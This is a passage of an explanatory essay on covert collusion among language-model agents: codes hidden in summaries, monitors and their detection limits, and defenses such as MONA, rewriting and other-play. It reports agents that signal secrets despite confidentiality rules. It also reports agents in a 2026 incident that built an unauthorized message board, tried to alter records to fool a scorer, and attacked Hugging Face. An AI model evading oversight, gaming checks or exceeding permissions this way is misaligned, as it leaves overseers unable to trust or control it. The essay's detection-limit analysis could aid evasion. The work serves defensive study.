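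When the sentences have a natural order, shared expectations can give agents a much larger code. Dineen and colleagues combined weather, time of day and elevation to make 64 sentences, so each could carry 6 bits. A sender and a receiver asked separately to match sentences to values would agree on 91 percent of the values, compared with under 2 percent by chance. When two copies of Sol played together and each chose its own matching, they started at 88 percent. They did as well with 64 sentences that differed only in a meaningless string of letters, which they may have matched in alphabetical order.

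With 64 sentences, feedback could not replace these expectations. When a programmed sender matched the sentences differently, the receiver was right about 3 percent of the time after 24 rounds. By then it had seen only 24 of the sentences, so it had no experience of the rest.

The agents in these tests were openly asked to coordinate, and in most of the tests they were told that each value had its own sentence. The results show that copies can find the same code without contact, but not that copies would do so when told to keep a secret. The results also suggest that secrets with a natural order are the easiest to pass on. A risk rating that runs from low to high has such an order, as the weather does, so a writer can reflect it in the tone of a summary without prior agreement.

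### How closely does this resemble real work?

The main experiment resembles ordinary work in some respects. Agents in a pipeline may also deal with each other repeatedly, keep records of earlier exchanges and find out whether a job succeeded. As in the ordering pipeline, the rule against disclosure appeared only in the instructions, while the score depended on the secret.

However, the score depended on nothing else, which is the largest difference from real work. The inspection log never changed, and the receiver could read it too, so the summary had no other purpose. The choice of sentence was the only thing that could help the receiver score. In a real pipeline, summaries differ mainly because the documents differ, and the second agent has to use their contents to do a real job. A pattern that depends on one confidential fact would be much harder to notice there.

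Feedback in real work is also less clear than in the experiment, where a guess scored if and only if it was right. A right guess may make success only slightly more likely, and an agent then needs many tries to distinguish the gain from luck. Many projects also take weeks to succeed or fail, and the subagents that worked on them may no longer be running by then.

Memory matters just as much. If an orchestrator starts each subagent with a new context, the subagents can't remember which wording worked before, although the orchestrator may remember their reports. The experiment's closest match to this setup paired a sender that lacked its history with a receiver that had one, and accuracy reached 39 percent. When only the sender had its history, accuracy was no better than chance.

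Other differences could make signaling easier in practice. A subagent that writes its own report has far more than four ways to phrase it, and a long-running pipeline may run for thousands of rounds instead of 24. The private values in the experiment were also bare numbers, whereas many real secrets are naturally associated with certain topics, such as trouble with news about staffing.

The experiment shows that some current models can develop a code without being trained to, even when their instructions forbid disclosure. It doesn't measure how often they would do so in ordinary work, where tasks aren't built around a single secret. We also can't tell from the scores whether the sender recognized that it was breaking the rule or merely repeated the sentences that had earned points.

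### A message board that nobody planned

The largest known case of unplanned coordination among language-model agents happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other.

About 1,200 language-model agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which draws on records that OpenAI shared. Between July 8 and July 13, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

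The agents coordinated in words. They posted questions, offers of help, results and warnings in clipped but mostly readable English, usually naming the sender and often the intended reader. The investigators could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. The agents had repurposed a shared system as their message board, so it was not an open channel, but the messages were explicit and nobody had to infer them from how an agent did its ordinary work.

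This is what we would expect if the objection about plain language is right. The agents wrote to each other once they could, and they had little reason to disguise their messages because they didn't expect anyone to penalize them for what they posted.

The agents did try to hide other things. Many believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, and at least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed a clear interest in altering those records. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the scorer, not people. The agents rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans, and only weakly, though the investigators can't rule out stronger examples, partly because they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. This fits the earlier argument that a team has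 a reason to hide something from an observer only if the team would be worse off when that observer detected it.

The agents also behaved like a team, although each one's score depended only on its own task. Many of the tasks were impossible, so the agents working on them shared the goal of finding a general way to get a passing score. Some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their earlier training, which might explain this, but the investigators did not examine that possibility. A developer therefore can't conclude from separate scores that agents have no common objective.

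The incident also offers some evidence that copies of a model tend to have the same ideas. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single internal OpenAI model. On July 9, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent set up its own, apparently without knowing about the first, and this time other agents adopted the idea.

### No documented case of coded actions in deployment

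The investigators looked for messages outside the main board and found a small amount. They did not investigate whether the agents were also signaling through choices in their ordinary work. Dineen and colleagues cite this same incident, in which the agents wrote their messages out, as their example from outside the laboratory. Their own evidence for codes in ordinary wording comes entirely from experiments. No one has yet documented agents in a deployed pipeline signaling through coded actions.

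The lack of a known case is weak evidence that agents don't signal this way, because signals sent through actions are harder to notice than explicit messages. On July 4, when agents were already leaving each other messages on an earlier board, their heavy use of the shared system caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. A subagent that signals by opening its summary with staffing instead of revenue adds no traffic that could draw attention in this way.

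## What can a monitor of an agent pipeline detect?

If a subagent signals trouble by opening its summary with staffing, it leaves evidence in the summary, the confidential file and the order that follows. A monitor's chance of finding the signal depends on which of these it can see and whether it can rerun the agents with something changed.

| What the monitor has | What it can check | What it still can't tell |
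|---|---|---|
| Single messages | Whether a message openly breaks a rule | Whether an acceptable message has a second meaning |
| A history of messages and actions | Whether the second agent's actions follow some feature of the first's messages | Whether that feature depends on the confidential file |
| The first agent's private inputs as well | Whether the messages depend on the file | Whether the second agent makes use of this |
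| The power to rerun the agents | Whether a new file changes the message, and a new message changes the action | Why the agents behave this way |

### When every message is acceptable

Suppose the four forms in the four-summary game are equally good, and an innocent subagent picks one at random. A subagent with a perfect code also uses each form a quarter of the time, because the four risk categories are equally likely. A screen that flags 1 percent of innocent summaries will therefore flag 1 percent of coded ones. If the suppliers' categories are unrelated, examining a thousand summaries together is no better for detecting the code than examining one.

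Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, states the general limit. Let α be the monitor's false-alarm rate, and let ε be the relative entropy between what the monitor sees from innocent agents and what it sees from signaling ones. Relative entropy measures how different two probability distributions are, and it is zero if they are identical. Whatever test the monitor uses, its detection rate is at most

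α + √(ε/2).

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, the monitor can catch at most 1.5 percent of cases in a single round. Over 100 independent rounds, ε adds up to 0.5 and the limit rises to 51 percent. In the four-summary game, ε is zero in every round, so a longer history doesn't help and the limit stays at α.

Ghanem also designs a detector for companies that can't look inside each other's agents. It combines five kinds of evidence: statistical dependence between agents' outputs and later outcomes, the effect of shuffling the agents' identities, unusual wording, timing, and patterns of tool use. The design uses runs without collusion to set the alarm threshold, to keep false alarms at 1 percent or 0.1 percent. But Ghanem labels every number in the results tables as a placeholder for experiments still to come, so the paper contains a design and a mathematical limit but no evidence yet of how well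 the detector works.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports measurements from simulated committees of language-model agents, which discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between two options. In some committees, one or more agents had secret instructions to push the option that the evidence didn't support. Before the vote, monitors that read the discussion caught between 10 and 25 percent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder had argued for the target option in public, so the monitors had little to detect. A program given every member's public position in every round caught only 5 percent, so the better monitors presumably picked up other cues in the wording.

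Even with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones if collusion is rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves collusion and the monitor catches 25 percent of those runs. In 100,000 runs it raises 25 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an investigator has to check about 41 alarms to find each real case.

Seeing the agents' final actions can help a monitor a great deal, but only if honest agents rarely produce the same outcome. Once the committee had voted, a rule that flagged any vote for the target identified successful collusion almost perfectly. In a second task, reviewing software changes, the same rule caught only 15 percent of successful collusion at the same false-alarm rate, because honest reviewers also approved some flawed changes.

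### What the private inputs add

Now suppose an auditor can open the confidential files behind 12 past summaries. If the forms have nothing to do with the files and each form is equally likely, the chance that all 12 summaries fit one particular code is 1/4¹². There are 24 one-to-one codes, so the chance that the summaries fit any of them is at most

24/4¹² = 24/16,777,216,

or about 1.4 in a million. The auditor doesn't have to know the code in advance. Messages that revealed nothing by themselves are nearly conclusive next to the files.

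The auditor should choose files from all four categories. If all 12 suppliers are low-risk, a subagent that always uses the same form will match a code perfectly even if it isn't signaling. If each category appears three times, the bound holds even for a subagent that prefers some forms, because that preference makes it less likely to match the four categories to four different forms by chance.

Real codes are rarely perfect, so the auditor might accept a few mismatches. The table shows how this affects false alarms and how often the auditor would catch a subagent that follows its code 90 percent of the time.

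| Summaries that must fit a code | False alarms, at most | Imperfect code caught |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0.00014% | 28% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.005% | 66% |
| 10 of 12 | 0.09% | 89% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.94% | 97% |

Twelve rounds are enough here because the auditor knows where to look. In free text, the code could be in the opening, the order of the parts or the choice of words. An auditor who tests 1,000 such features and requires all 12 summaries to fit has at most a 0.14 percent chance of a false alarm. If only 9 of the 12 have to fit, the same search could produce about nine false matches, so a wide search needs either a stricter threshold or more rounds.

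### When honest work also depends on private inputs

A match between file and summary can be innocent. Suppose half of the public reports mention labor troubles, and the file is troubling for 80 percent of those suppliers and 20 percent of the others. An honest subagent opens its summary with staffing whenever the public report mentions labor troubles. Each opening then carries 0.28 bits of information about whether the file is troubling, even though the subagent never used the file.

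The auditor can correct for this by measuring only the dependence that the task doesn't explain. Let S be the private input, A the action and C the content that the task requires. The test quantity is the conditional mutual information

I(S;A|C) = Σ p(s,a,c) log₂ [ p(s,a|c) / (p(s|c) p(a|c)) ].

Conditional mutual information measures how many bits the action reveals about the private input to someone who already knows the required content. For the honest subagent it is zero, because the public report fully determines the opening. If the subagent chose its opening from the file alone, the value would be 0.72 bits, because the report already reveals the other 0.28.

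Estimates from a small sample come out above zero even when there is no leak. With four categories and four forms, the average excess is about 6.5/N bits for N summaries, or 0.065 bits for a hundred. If the auditor first sorts the summaries into ten kinds of report, the excess is roughly ten times as large. A permutation test accounts for this excess. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the files among summaries of similar reports, recalculates the estimate each time and checks how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high as the real one.

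The test's main weakness is that useful actions also depend on private inputs. A subagent that reads a codebase and recommends a repair has to write different things about different codebases, so C should include everything the recommendation properly needs. Leaving something out makes honest work look like a leak, while including too much, for instance by treating the exact wording as required, hides the leak from the calculation. No formula determines what C should include. The ordering pipeline is an easy case, because the confidentiality rule implies that the summary shouldn't depend on the file at all.

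An auditor who can rerun the first subagent can test this more cleanly by keeping the public report the same and changing only the file. If the subagent opens with staffing in 45 of 50 runs with a troubling file and in 5 of 50 with a reassuring one, the file must be causing the difference. The result doesn't distinguish a signal from an accidental leak, but that may not matter for enforcing the confidentiality rule, since both break it.

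### Is anyone listening?

The auditor also has to test the receiver to find out whether a leak works as communication. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signaling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what another agent does. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which the agents could send messages without penalty. The messages predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. A monitor that measured only the mutual information between messages and the sender's actions would have wrongly reported communication.

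This pattern was a by-product of the task and the design of the agents' neural networks. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also concludes that a receiver may ignore messages, however informative they are.

Lowe and colleagues propose measuring whether an agent listens by changing the messages it receives. Their test, the causal influence of communication, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, holds everything else it sees constant, and measures how much its choice of action changes. Holding the situation constant is essential, as one of their examples shows. The sender truthfully announces its move and the receiver always picks the best reply, but the best reply depends on payoffs that change every round. Averaged over many rounds, the message and the reply look unrelated, even though the receiver relies on every message.

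In the ordering pipeline, the auditor would give the second subagent two summaries with the same facts but different openings. If the order changes, the opening affected it. The cause could be ordinary reading, since anyone might take an opening about staffing as a hint that staffing matters. To find out, the auditor can repeat the test on a copy of the second subagent with no history of earlier rounds. If only the version with the history responds to the opening, it probably learned the meaning from its partner. The sentence-selection experiment used both tests, replacing sentences and removing histories.

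Schroeder de Witt warns that an overseer can no longer test agents by posing as one of them once the agents can authenticate each other's messages. A pipeline's operator is in a stronger position than an outside auditor because it controls the entire context each agent receives.

### Comparing the receiver with an outsider

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison between an insider and an outsider into a general measure of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside one that looks innocent. It compares how much a text helps the Receiver, a reader that may know the code, with how much it helps the Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it. This method doesn't need a sample of normal text. Detectors usually compare a suspicious text with such a sample,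 but nobody has a reliable sample of a language model's output that is known to contain no hidden messages.

The auditor picks a task with known answers and scores both readers with and without the text. If the text raises the Receiver's score by I_rec and the Sentinel's by I_sen, the steganographic gap is I_rec − I_sen. Dividing by I_rec gives the normalized gap,

1 − I_sen / I_rec.

In the four-summary game, seeing the summary's form raises the accuracy of a receiver that knows the code from 25 to 100 percent, while an outsider's accuracy stays at 25 percent. The gap is therefore 75 percentage points, and the normalized gap is 1.

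Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that wrote notes to themselves while solving a problem, so each model was both sender and receiver. In one experiment, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips. They trained one version to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, another to use "East" and "West" as well, and a third without code words.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalized gap |
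|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code words | 0.92 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |
| Two code words | No code words | 0.70 |
| Same version as the Sentinel | Same version as the Receiver | About 0 |

The middle two Sentinels were each missing two code words, but their gaps were very different. The auditor therefore has to measure how well an outsider can read a code. In another test, Sentinels with more time to think worked out the code words more often, and the gap shrank.

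The audit gives a false alarm if the Sentinel does badly for some other reason, such as being a weaker model. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several Sentinels and taking a gap more seriously if it persists with capable ones. The audit can also miss a code if auditors underestimate what the Receiver can do or score the wrong task. For example, when Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in a model's notes but left the numbers alone, there was almost no gap on arithmetic answers but a large one on whether the notes mentioned being evaluated.

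The method works only if the auditor can capture the message and show it to both readers, observe their responses without real-world consequences, and see the message's effect within the test. In an ordering pipeline, the auditor could meet all three requirements by using old files and simulated orders.

A gap of zero doesn't show that a summary is harmless. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants were always accepted. The model learned to describe the English in a negative tone and the Welsh in a positive one, without naming their nationality. Its decisions matched the biased data about 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a rule based on income and expenses. But anyone can read a negative tone, so an untrained Sentinel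 predicted the decisions just as well, and there was no positive gap.

Under a confidentiality rule, that is a missed violation. The same would happen if the agents and the Sentinel were all copies of one model and the agents used any code that the copies share from the start. Changing the private input and checking whether the summary changes would still reveal the leak.

### Auditing the team's results

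*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for collusion in agents' results as well as their messages. The agents talk for several rounds and then make choices, such as who takes which software ticket. Each agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The advantage of a two-agent coalition is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. A language model also reads the conversations and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

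In the main test, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. The pair's advantage was higher with the channel than without it in 11 of 19 models. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in at least 11 models about a third of the time. The average change across all models was +0.31, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to +1.19, so the test found no reliable effect on actions.

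The collusion rating did rise reliably, by 0.51 points. Some of that rise may be a false alarm. In the example Nakamura and colleagues give from these runs, one agent claims a task and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which is what good teammates would do. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of secrecy. To check the rating model, three people rated 36 of the conversations. On the simplest question, whether collusion occurred, the model ranked the conversations much as they did (a rank correlation of 0.67). It agreed with them less on two questions about manipulating other agents (0.37 and 0.42).

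One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show a higher advantage in a follow-up with 50 runs per condition, averaging 2.18 with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues chose this model for the follow-up because its first result was high, and they call the finding exploratory.

Reading the private channel worked well when the agents were told to collude and did so in plain words. A monitor that posted suspicious messages from that channel to the public board cut the pair's average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42.

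A regret-based audit has a more basic limitation in the ordering pipeline, because it detects agents that do well at the others' expense, while a cooperative code makes the whole team do better. The warning sign would be results that are too good. A second subagent that can only guess among four categories has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of getting at least 9 out of 12 right. An auditor could notice such a score without reading any summaries. In real work, though, it is rarely so clear how well an agent could do with only the information it was allowed to have.

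### Looking inside the agents

A company that runs its own models can also inspect their activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to recognize colluding committee members. It detected 86 percent of attempts to collude before the vote, with 1 percent false alarms. That was far more than any monitor that read only text detected.

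Most of that success came from detecting the secret instructions. Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents the same instructions plus a note saying they had declined to follow them. When the probe's input included the instructions and private messages, it separated colluders from refusers perfectly. When Mohsin and Rahman removed these and scored the same public messages again, the probe ranked a colluder above a refuser only 61 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). A second probe, trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen freely whether to collude, did so 73 percent of the time. It caught 45 percent of attempts at the 1 percent false-alarm rate.

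Subagents that develop a code on their own have no instruction to collude, so a probe that looks for one would find nothing. In a further experiment, though, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights without giving them instructions about it, and the probes still separated them from honest agents almost perfectly. But those agents had a goal that conflicted with the committee's. The benchmark has no agents that developed a code only because it helped them do their job, so nobody knows whether a probe would recognize them.

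### Does limiting the bits limit the harm?

If a monitor can't find every signal, an operator might settle for limiting the leak to a few bits. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered this option for ordinary software. A customer gives confidential data to a program that must not pass it on to the program's owner. But the owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To eliminate the leak, Lampson proposes that the customer work out the bill, leaving the program only the option of refusing the job.

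Lampson sorts leaks into three kinds of channel. Some leaks travel through stored data that others can read, and some through legitimate outputs such as the bill. The rest use covert channels, which aren't meant to carry information at all, such as how much the service slows down the computer. A summary would count as a legitimate output, even if an overseer can't read the signal in it. Lampson doubts that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggests limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding alternative to blocking them.

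Schroeder de Witt argues that this alternative fails when the sender and receiver are strategic agents. A program that leaks ten arbitrary bits of a customer's record will probably reveal nothing important. Two agents with similar knowledge of the world can each work out which fact matters most, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The channel then only has to carry a yes or a no. A limit on bits therefore supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three things is true:

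1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The agents lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact.

The third exception is easy to test with numbers. Suppose the fact is equally likely to be true or false, so its entropy is one bit. The table shows the maximum accuracy of the receiver's guess for a given amount of information about the fact.

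| Bits about the fact | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 100% |

The third condition as stated is too weak, because half a bit is below the entropy and so meets it, yet allows 89 percent accuracy. Schroeder de Witt says elsewhere in the note that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the fact, which fits the table better. The table also shows that a strict enough limit does restrict harm, since at 0.01 bits the receiver does little better than guessing. The limit has to cover everything the agents send about that fact, because a hundred summaries about the same supplier, at 0.01 bits each, could add up to a full bit.

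The first exception also needs qualifying, because a sender that isn't strategic can still leak the worst fact by accident. A team trained to place good orders, meanwhile, has a reason to send the most useful fact, which may not be the most harmful one. The two are the same in the ordering pipeline but may differ in other pipelines. If they do, the argument gives less reason to expect the worst case.

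The second exception is hard to rely on if agents can learn from feedback. In the sentence-selection experiment, one bit of feedback per round was enough for some pairs to build a shared code. An operator would have to show that the agents can't learn the missing knowledge while they work.

The argument works well against loose limits, including Lampson's tens of bits, but less well against very strict ones. It is also a reason to prefer monitors that measure consequences over those that count bits. Anwar and colleagues point out that a single decisive bit can produce a large steganographic gap, while a long hidden message about something irrelevant produces almost none. Schroeder de Witt cautions that the effects may become visible too late to prevent the harm. Replaying old files before the pipeline places any real orders would avoid some of that delay, but it can't reveal a code that the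 agents develop later.

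## Which designs remove the reason or the means to signal?

An operator who can't detect every signal can instead redesign the pipeline so that signaling doesn't help the team, signals can't reach other agents, or the agents never settle on a shared code.

### Changing who knows what

If the company let the second subagent read the supplier file, the team would be partially nested, so the first subagent would have nothing left to signal about the supplier. This is the most complete remedy in theory, but the company can't use it in the ordering pipeline, because the rule exists to keep the file from the second subagent.

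The company can get the same result by not giving the file to the first subagent, which only has to summarize a public report and can't signal the contents of a file it has never seen. If another part of the work needs the file, the company can assign that part to an agent whose output never reaches the second subagent. This takes an extra agent and works only if the separation holds. It didn't hold in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents were also supposed to be isolated.

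### A supported place to coordinate

The operator could respond to that incident by giving agents a message board and monitoring it. The July agents wrote to each other mostly in readable English, so a monitor could have followed much of what they were doing. A board also removes the reason to signal when the only obstacle to communication is a link that is too narrow or unreliable.

As with the ordering pipeline's shared log, though, a board doesn't help when a rule forbids the content.

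Another objection is that offering agents a board may teach them to look for one wherever they are. OpenAI trains its models to use an official collaboration tool when several agents share a task. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents in some training runs occasionally improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off. OpenAI believes the habit generalized from training with the tool, where collaborating helps. However, these agents had no official channel at the time, so their behavior doesn't show that agents with a good board would also build a hidden one.

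A board can also spread bad ideas. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. A monitor might have seen the post, but someone would have had to intervene within minutes. Penalizing agents for what they post also gives them a reason to communicate elsewhere. A board therefore suits agents that share a task and are allowed to share information, but is a poor fit for agents meant to work separately.

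### Rewarding each step on its own

In training, the first subagent has a reason to learn a code because its reward includes the result of the order. Developers can remove that reason by rewarding the subagent only for the quality of its summary.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method. An ordinary learning agent chooses each action to maximize its immediate reward plus everything it expects to earn later. Under MONA it maximizes only

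r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must make that judgment without seeing how things turned out.

They tested it on a loan task like the one in the previous section, in which a model rewrites each application and then decides on it using its rewrite. Here the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. As before, nationality predicted the correct decision better than the applicant's finances did.

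With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. It too had learned to convey nationality through tone. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, its score fell sharply. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

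In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned more reward for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality through tone without naming it. The researchers suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training. A covert signal can therefore develop without a penalty for being caught.

The method fails if results influence the overseer's judgment. In one variant, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by passing it to a frozen decision-maker and checking the outcome. The model soon learned to signal nationality through tone again. Freezing the downstream agent is not enough if the upstream agent still gets more reward when the downstream agent does well.

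MONA lowers the measured score almost by definition, and it rules out good strategies that an overseer wouldn't recognize as good. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for systems of the time. Their evidence on hidden messages comes from one small model and a two-step task.

The method also doesn't stop accidental leaks, or agents that learn to signal within their context after training. To address the second problem, an operator can withhold the order's outcome from the subagents, since the pairs in the sentence-selection experiment needed feedback to build their codes. But then the subagents also can't use the outcome to learn how to write more useful summaries.

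### Fixing the format

If no rule or reward can remove the reason to signal, the operator can limit how much information an output can carry. A table with fixed rows removes the choices of order and phrasing that let a single summary carry more than 14 bits, but it may leave other choices. If the subagent can round each of ten figures up or down, for example, the table can still carry 10 bits. Having ordinary software copy the figures from the report would remove this choice, but it would also lose whatever judgment the subagent would have added.

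Closing one route may only divert the signal to another. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) studied Hanabi agents that often played a card as soon as their partner revealed its color. Color alone doesn't show that a card is playable, and based on the literal information alone, these plays should have failed 41 percent of the time. They failed only 0.8 percent of the time because the hint had come to mean "play this".

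When Fukushima and Puphal blocked the immediate response, the average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1. Many of the blocked plays reappeared a turn later and failed no more often than before. The researchers then chose the eight kinds of play that contributed most to the agents' advantage over the literal odds. The losses from blocking each kind separately added up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, but about two thirds of the advantage remained.

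These blocks restricted what the receiver could do rather than what the sender could say, so they are only indirect evidence about output formats. The agents also could not retrain, and agents that keep learning might find still more routes.

### Letting a separate program choose

The first subagent could decide what the summary must include, and a program that never sees the file could choose among equivalent ways to write it. In the four-summary game, the second subagent's accuracy then falls back to 25 percent. If the program always picks the form that suits other readers best, the team also avoids the penalty c.

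The program can make a choice for the subagent only when it can identify the options as equivalent. It can put the paragraphs in a standard order, but the subagent still chooses between two equally relevant facts when there is room for only one. The case for this design rests on the theory rather than on experiments.

### Adding noise

Noise makes a signal less reliable but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose a file is equally likely to be reassuring or troubling, and a program switches the summary's opening in 30 percent of cases. One opening then carries at most 0.12 bits instead of 1, and the second subagent reads it correctly 70 percent of the time. But if it goes with the majority of nine summaries of the same supplier, it is right 90 percent of the time, and with 25 summaries this rises to 98 percent.

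The capacity falls to zero only if half of the openings are switched, which amounts to tossing a coin for each one. Noise also penalizes honest work. If an innocent subagent always uses the better opening, switching 30 percent of its openings loses 0.3c per summary on average. A program that always restores the better opening blocks the same signal and loses nothing, so noise makes sense only for features that a program can't standardize. Adding noise to the facts would lead to wrong orders.

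### Rewriting messages

Another model can rewrite each message in its own words. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) explains that an ideal rewriter, which uses only a message's meaning and never sees the secret, removes any code in the wording but keeps any code in the choice of what to say. For example, if the first subagent mentions a staffing dispute only when the file is troubling, a faithful rewriter keeps the mention, so the signal still gets through.

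Dineen and colleagues had a separate copy of Sol rewrite the final messages from ten games between copies of Sol. The rewriting copy saw only the public report and the message. The receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 45 percent, still above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

In three further games, the researchers rewrote every message from the first round. The pairs learned more slowly, but by round 60 the receivers were right 75, 87.5 and 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent in matched games without rewriting. The pairs could adapt because their feedback depended on the rewritten messages, so the sender could keep using whatever differences survived the rewriting.

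A heavier rewrite removes more of the code but also more of the content. Anwar and colleagues trained models to hide information in loan summaries, and four of the codes used sentence structure or syntax. A light rewriter removed only one of the four and left the others readable at least 84 percent of the time. An aggressive rewriter made all four harder to read but blurred details such as high expenses. On ordinary summaries with no code, overall accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points, but the errors shifted toward wrongly accepting applications. Accuracy rose to 74 percent on applications that deserved acceptance and fell to 59 percent on those that deserved rejection, so an operator who checked only the average would miss most of the damage.

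Choosing a rewriter is also difficult. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that a weak model may miss important content, while a copy of the suspect model might collude with it. The paper also warns against infrequent rewriting, because agents could do their hidden reasoning between rewrites and then put the result into the plain meaning of a message. This is a reason to rewrite at every handoff in a pipeline, not only at the end.

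### New partners and empty histories

A pair that never works together twice has little chance to build a private code. Clearing agents' histories also works against such codes. In the sentence-selection experiment, emptying the receiver's history reduced accuracy even in the three games with constant rewriting. But an agent whose history is cleared forgets what it has learned about the job as well as about its partner.

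Rotating partners within a fixed group may not be enough, because the whole group can settle on one code. Neither measure affects codes that copies of a model share from the start, as copies of Sol did with the weather sentences.

When pairs of agents are trained separately, each pair can still form an arbitrary code, but the codes are incompatible across pairs, as in Hanabi. Researchers who wanted agents to work with partners they hadn't trained with therefore looked for training methods that avoid arbitrary codes.

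### Other-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point. When paired with a stranger who separately settled on one of the nine, they match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Both would do better to pull the tenth lever, the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

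Other-play trains agents to make that choice. The designer first lists the relabelings that leave the task unchanged, such as swapping the colors in Hanabi. At the start of each training game, each agent gets its own random relabeling, so one player's red may be the other's blue. Formally, the agents maximize

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabeling. A code that depends on arbitrary labels now fails in training, so it earns nothing. In the four-summary game with interchangeable forms and categories, no code does better than 25 percent, and any penalty for using the other forms makes silence the best policy.

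In Hanabi, agents from separate runs of the older SAD method averaged 2.52 points when paired with each other. Adding other-play raised the average to 15.32, and also training agents to predict whether each card was playable raised it to 22.07. Other-play barely changed agents' scores with their own training partners.

Some private codes survived relabeling. For example, one agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works whatever the colors are called. The designer also has to know the relabelings in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) relaxes this requirement by learning approximate symmetries, including some that aren't simple relabelings. Agents trained with 11 of these symmetries averaged 23.59 points in Hanabi when paired with transformed versions of themselves. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found that in another game, Yokai, other-play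 agents from different implementations cooperated about as well as those from different runs of the same code.

Language is harder to relabel. "Staffing" and "trouble" are not interchangeable with other words, so a code built on their natural association could survive.

### Off-belief learning

Conventions form because agents infer private information from each other's choices. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train agents not to make such inferences:

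1. Start with a policy π₀ that acts at random.
2. Train a model to estimate what is hidden, assuming that π₀ chose every past action. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing about its reasons, but a card it calls green is still green.
3. Train a new policy, π₁. For each action, draw a possible hidden state from that estimate, simulate the partner's reply under π₁, and learn from the result.
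4. To allow one layer of interpretation, repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀.

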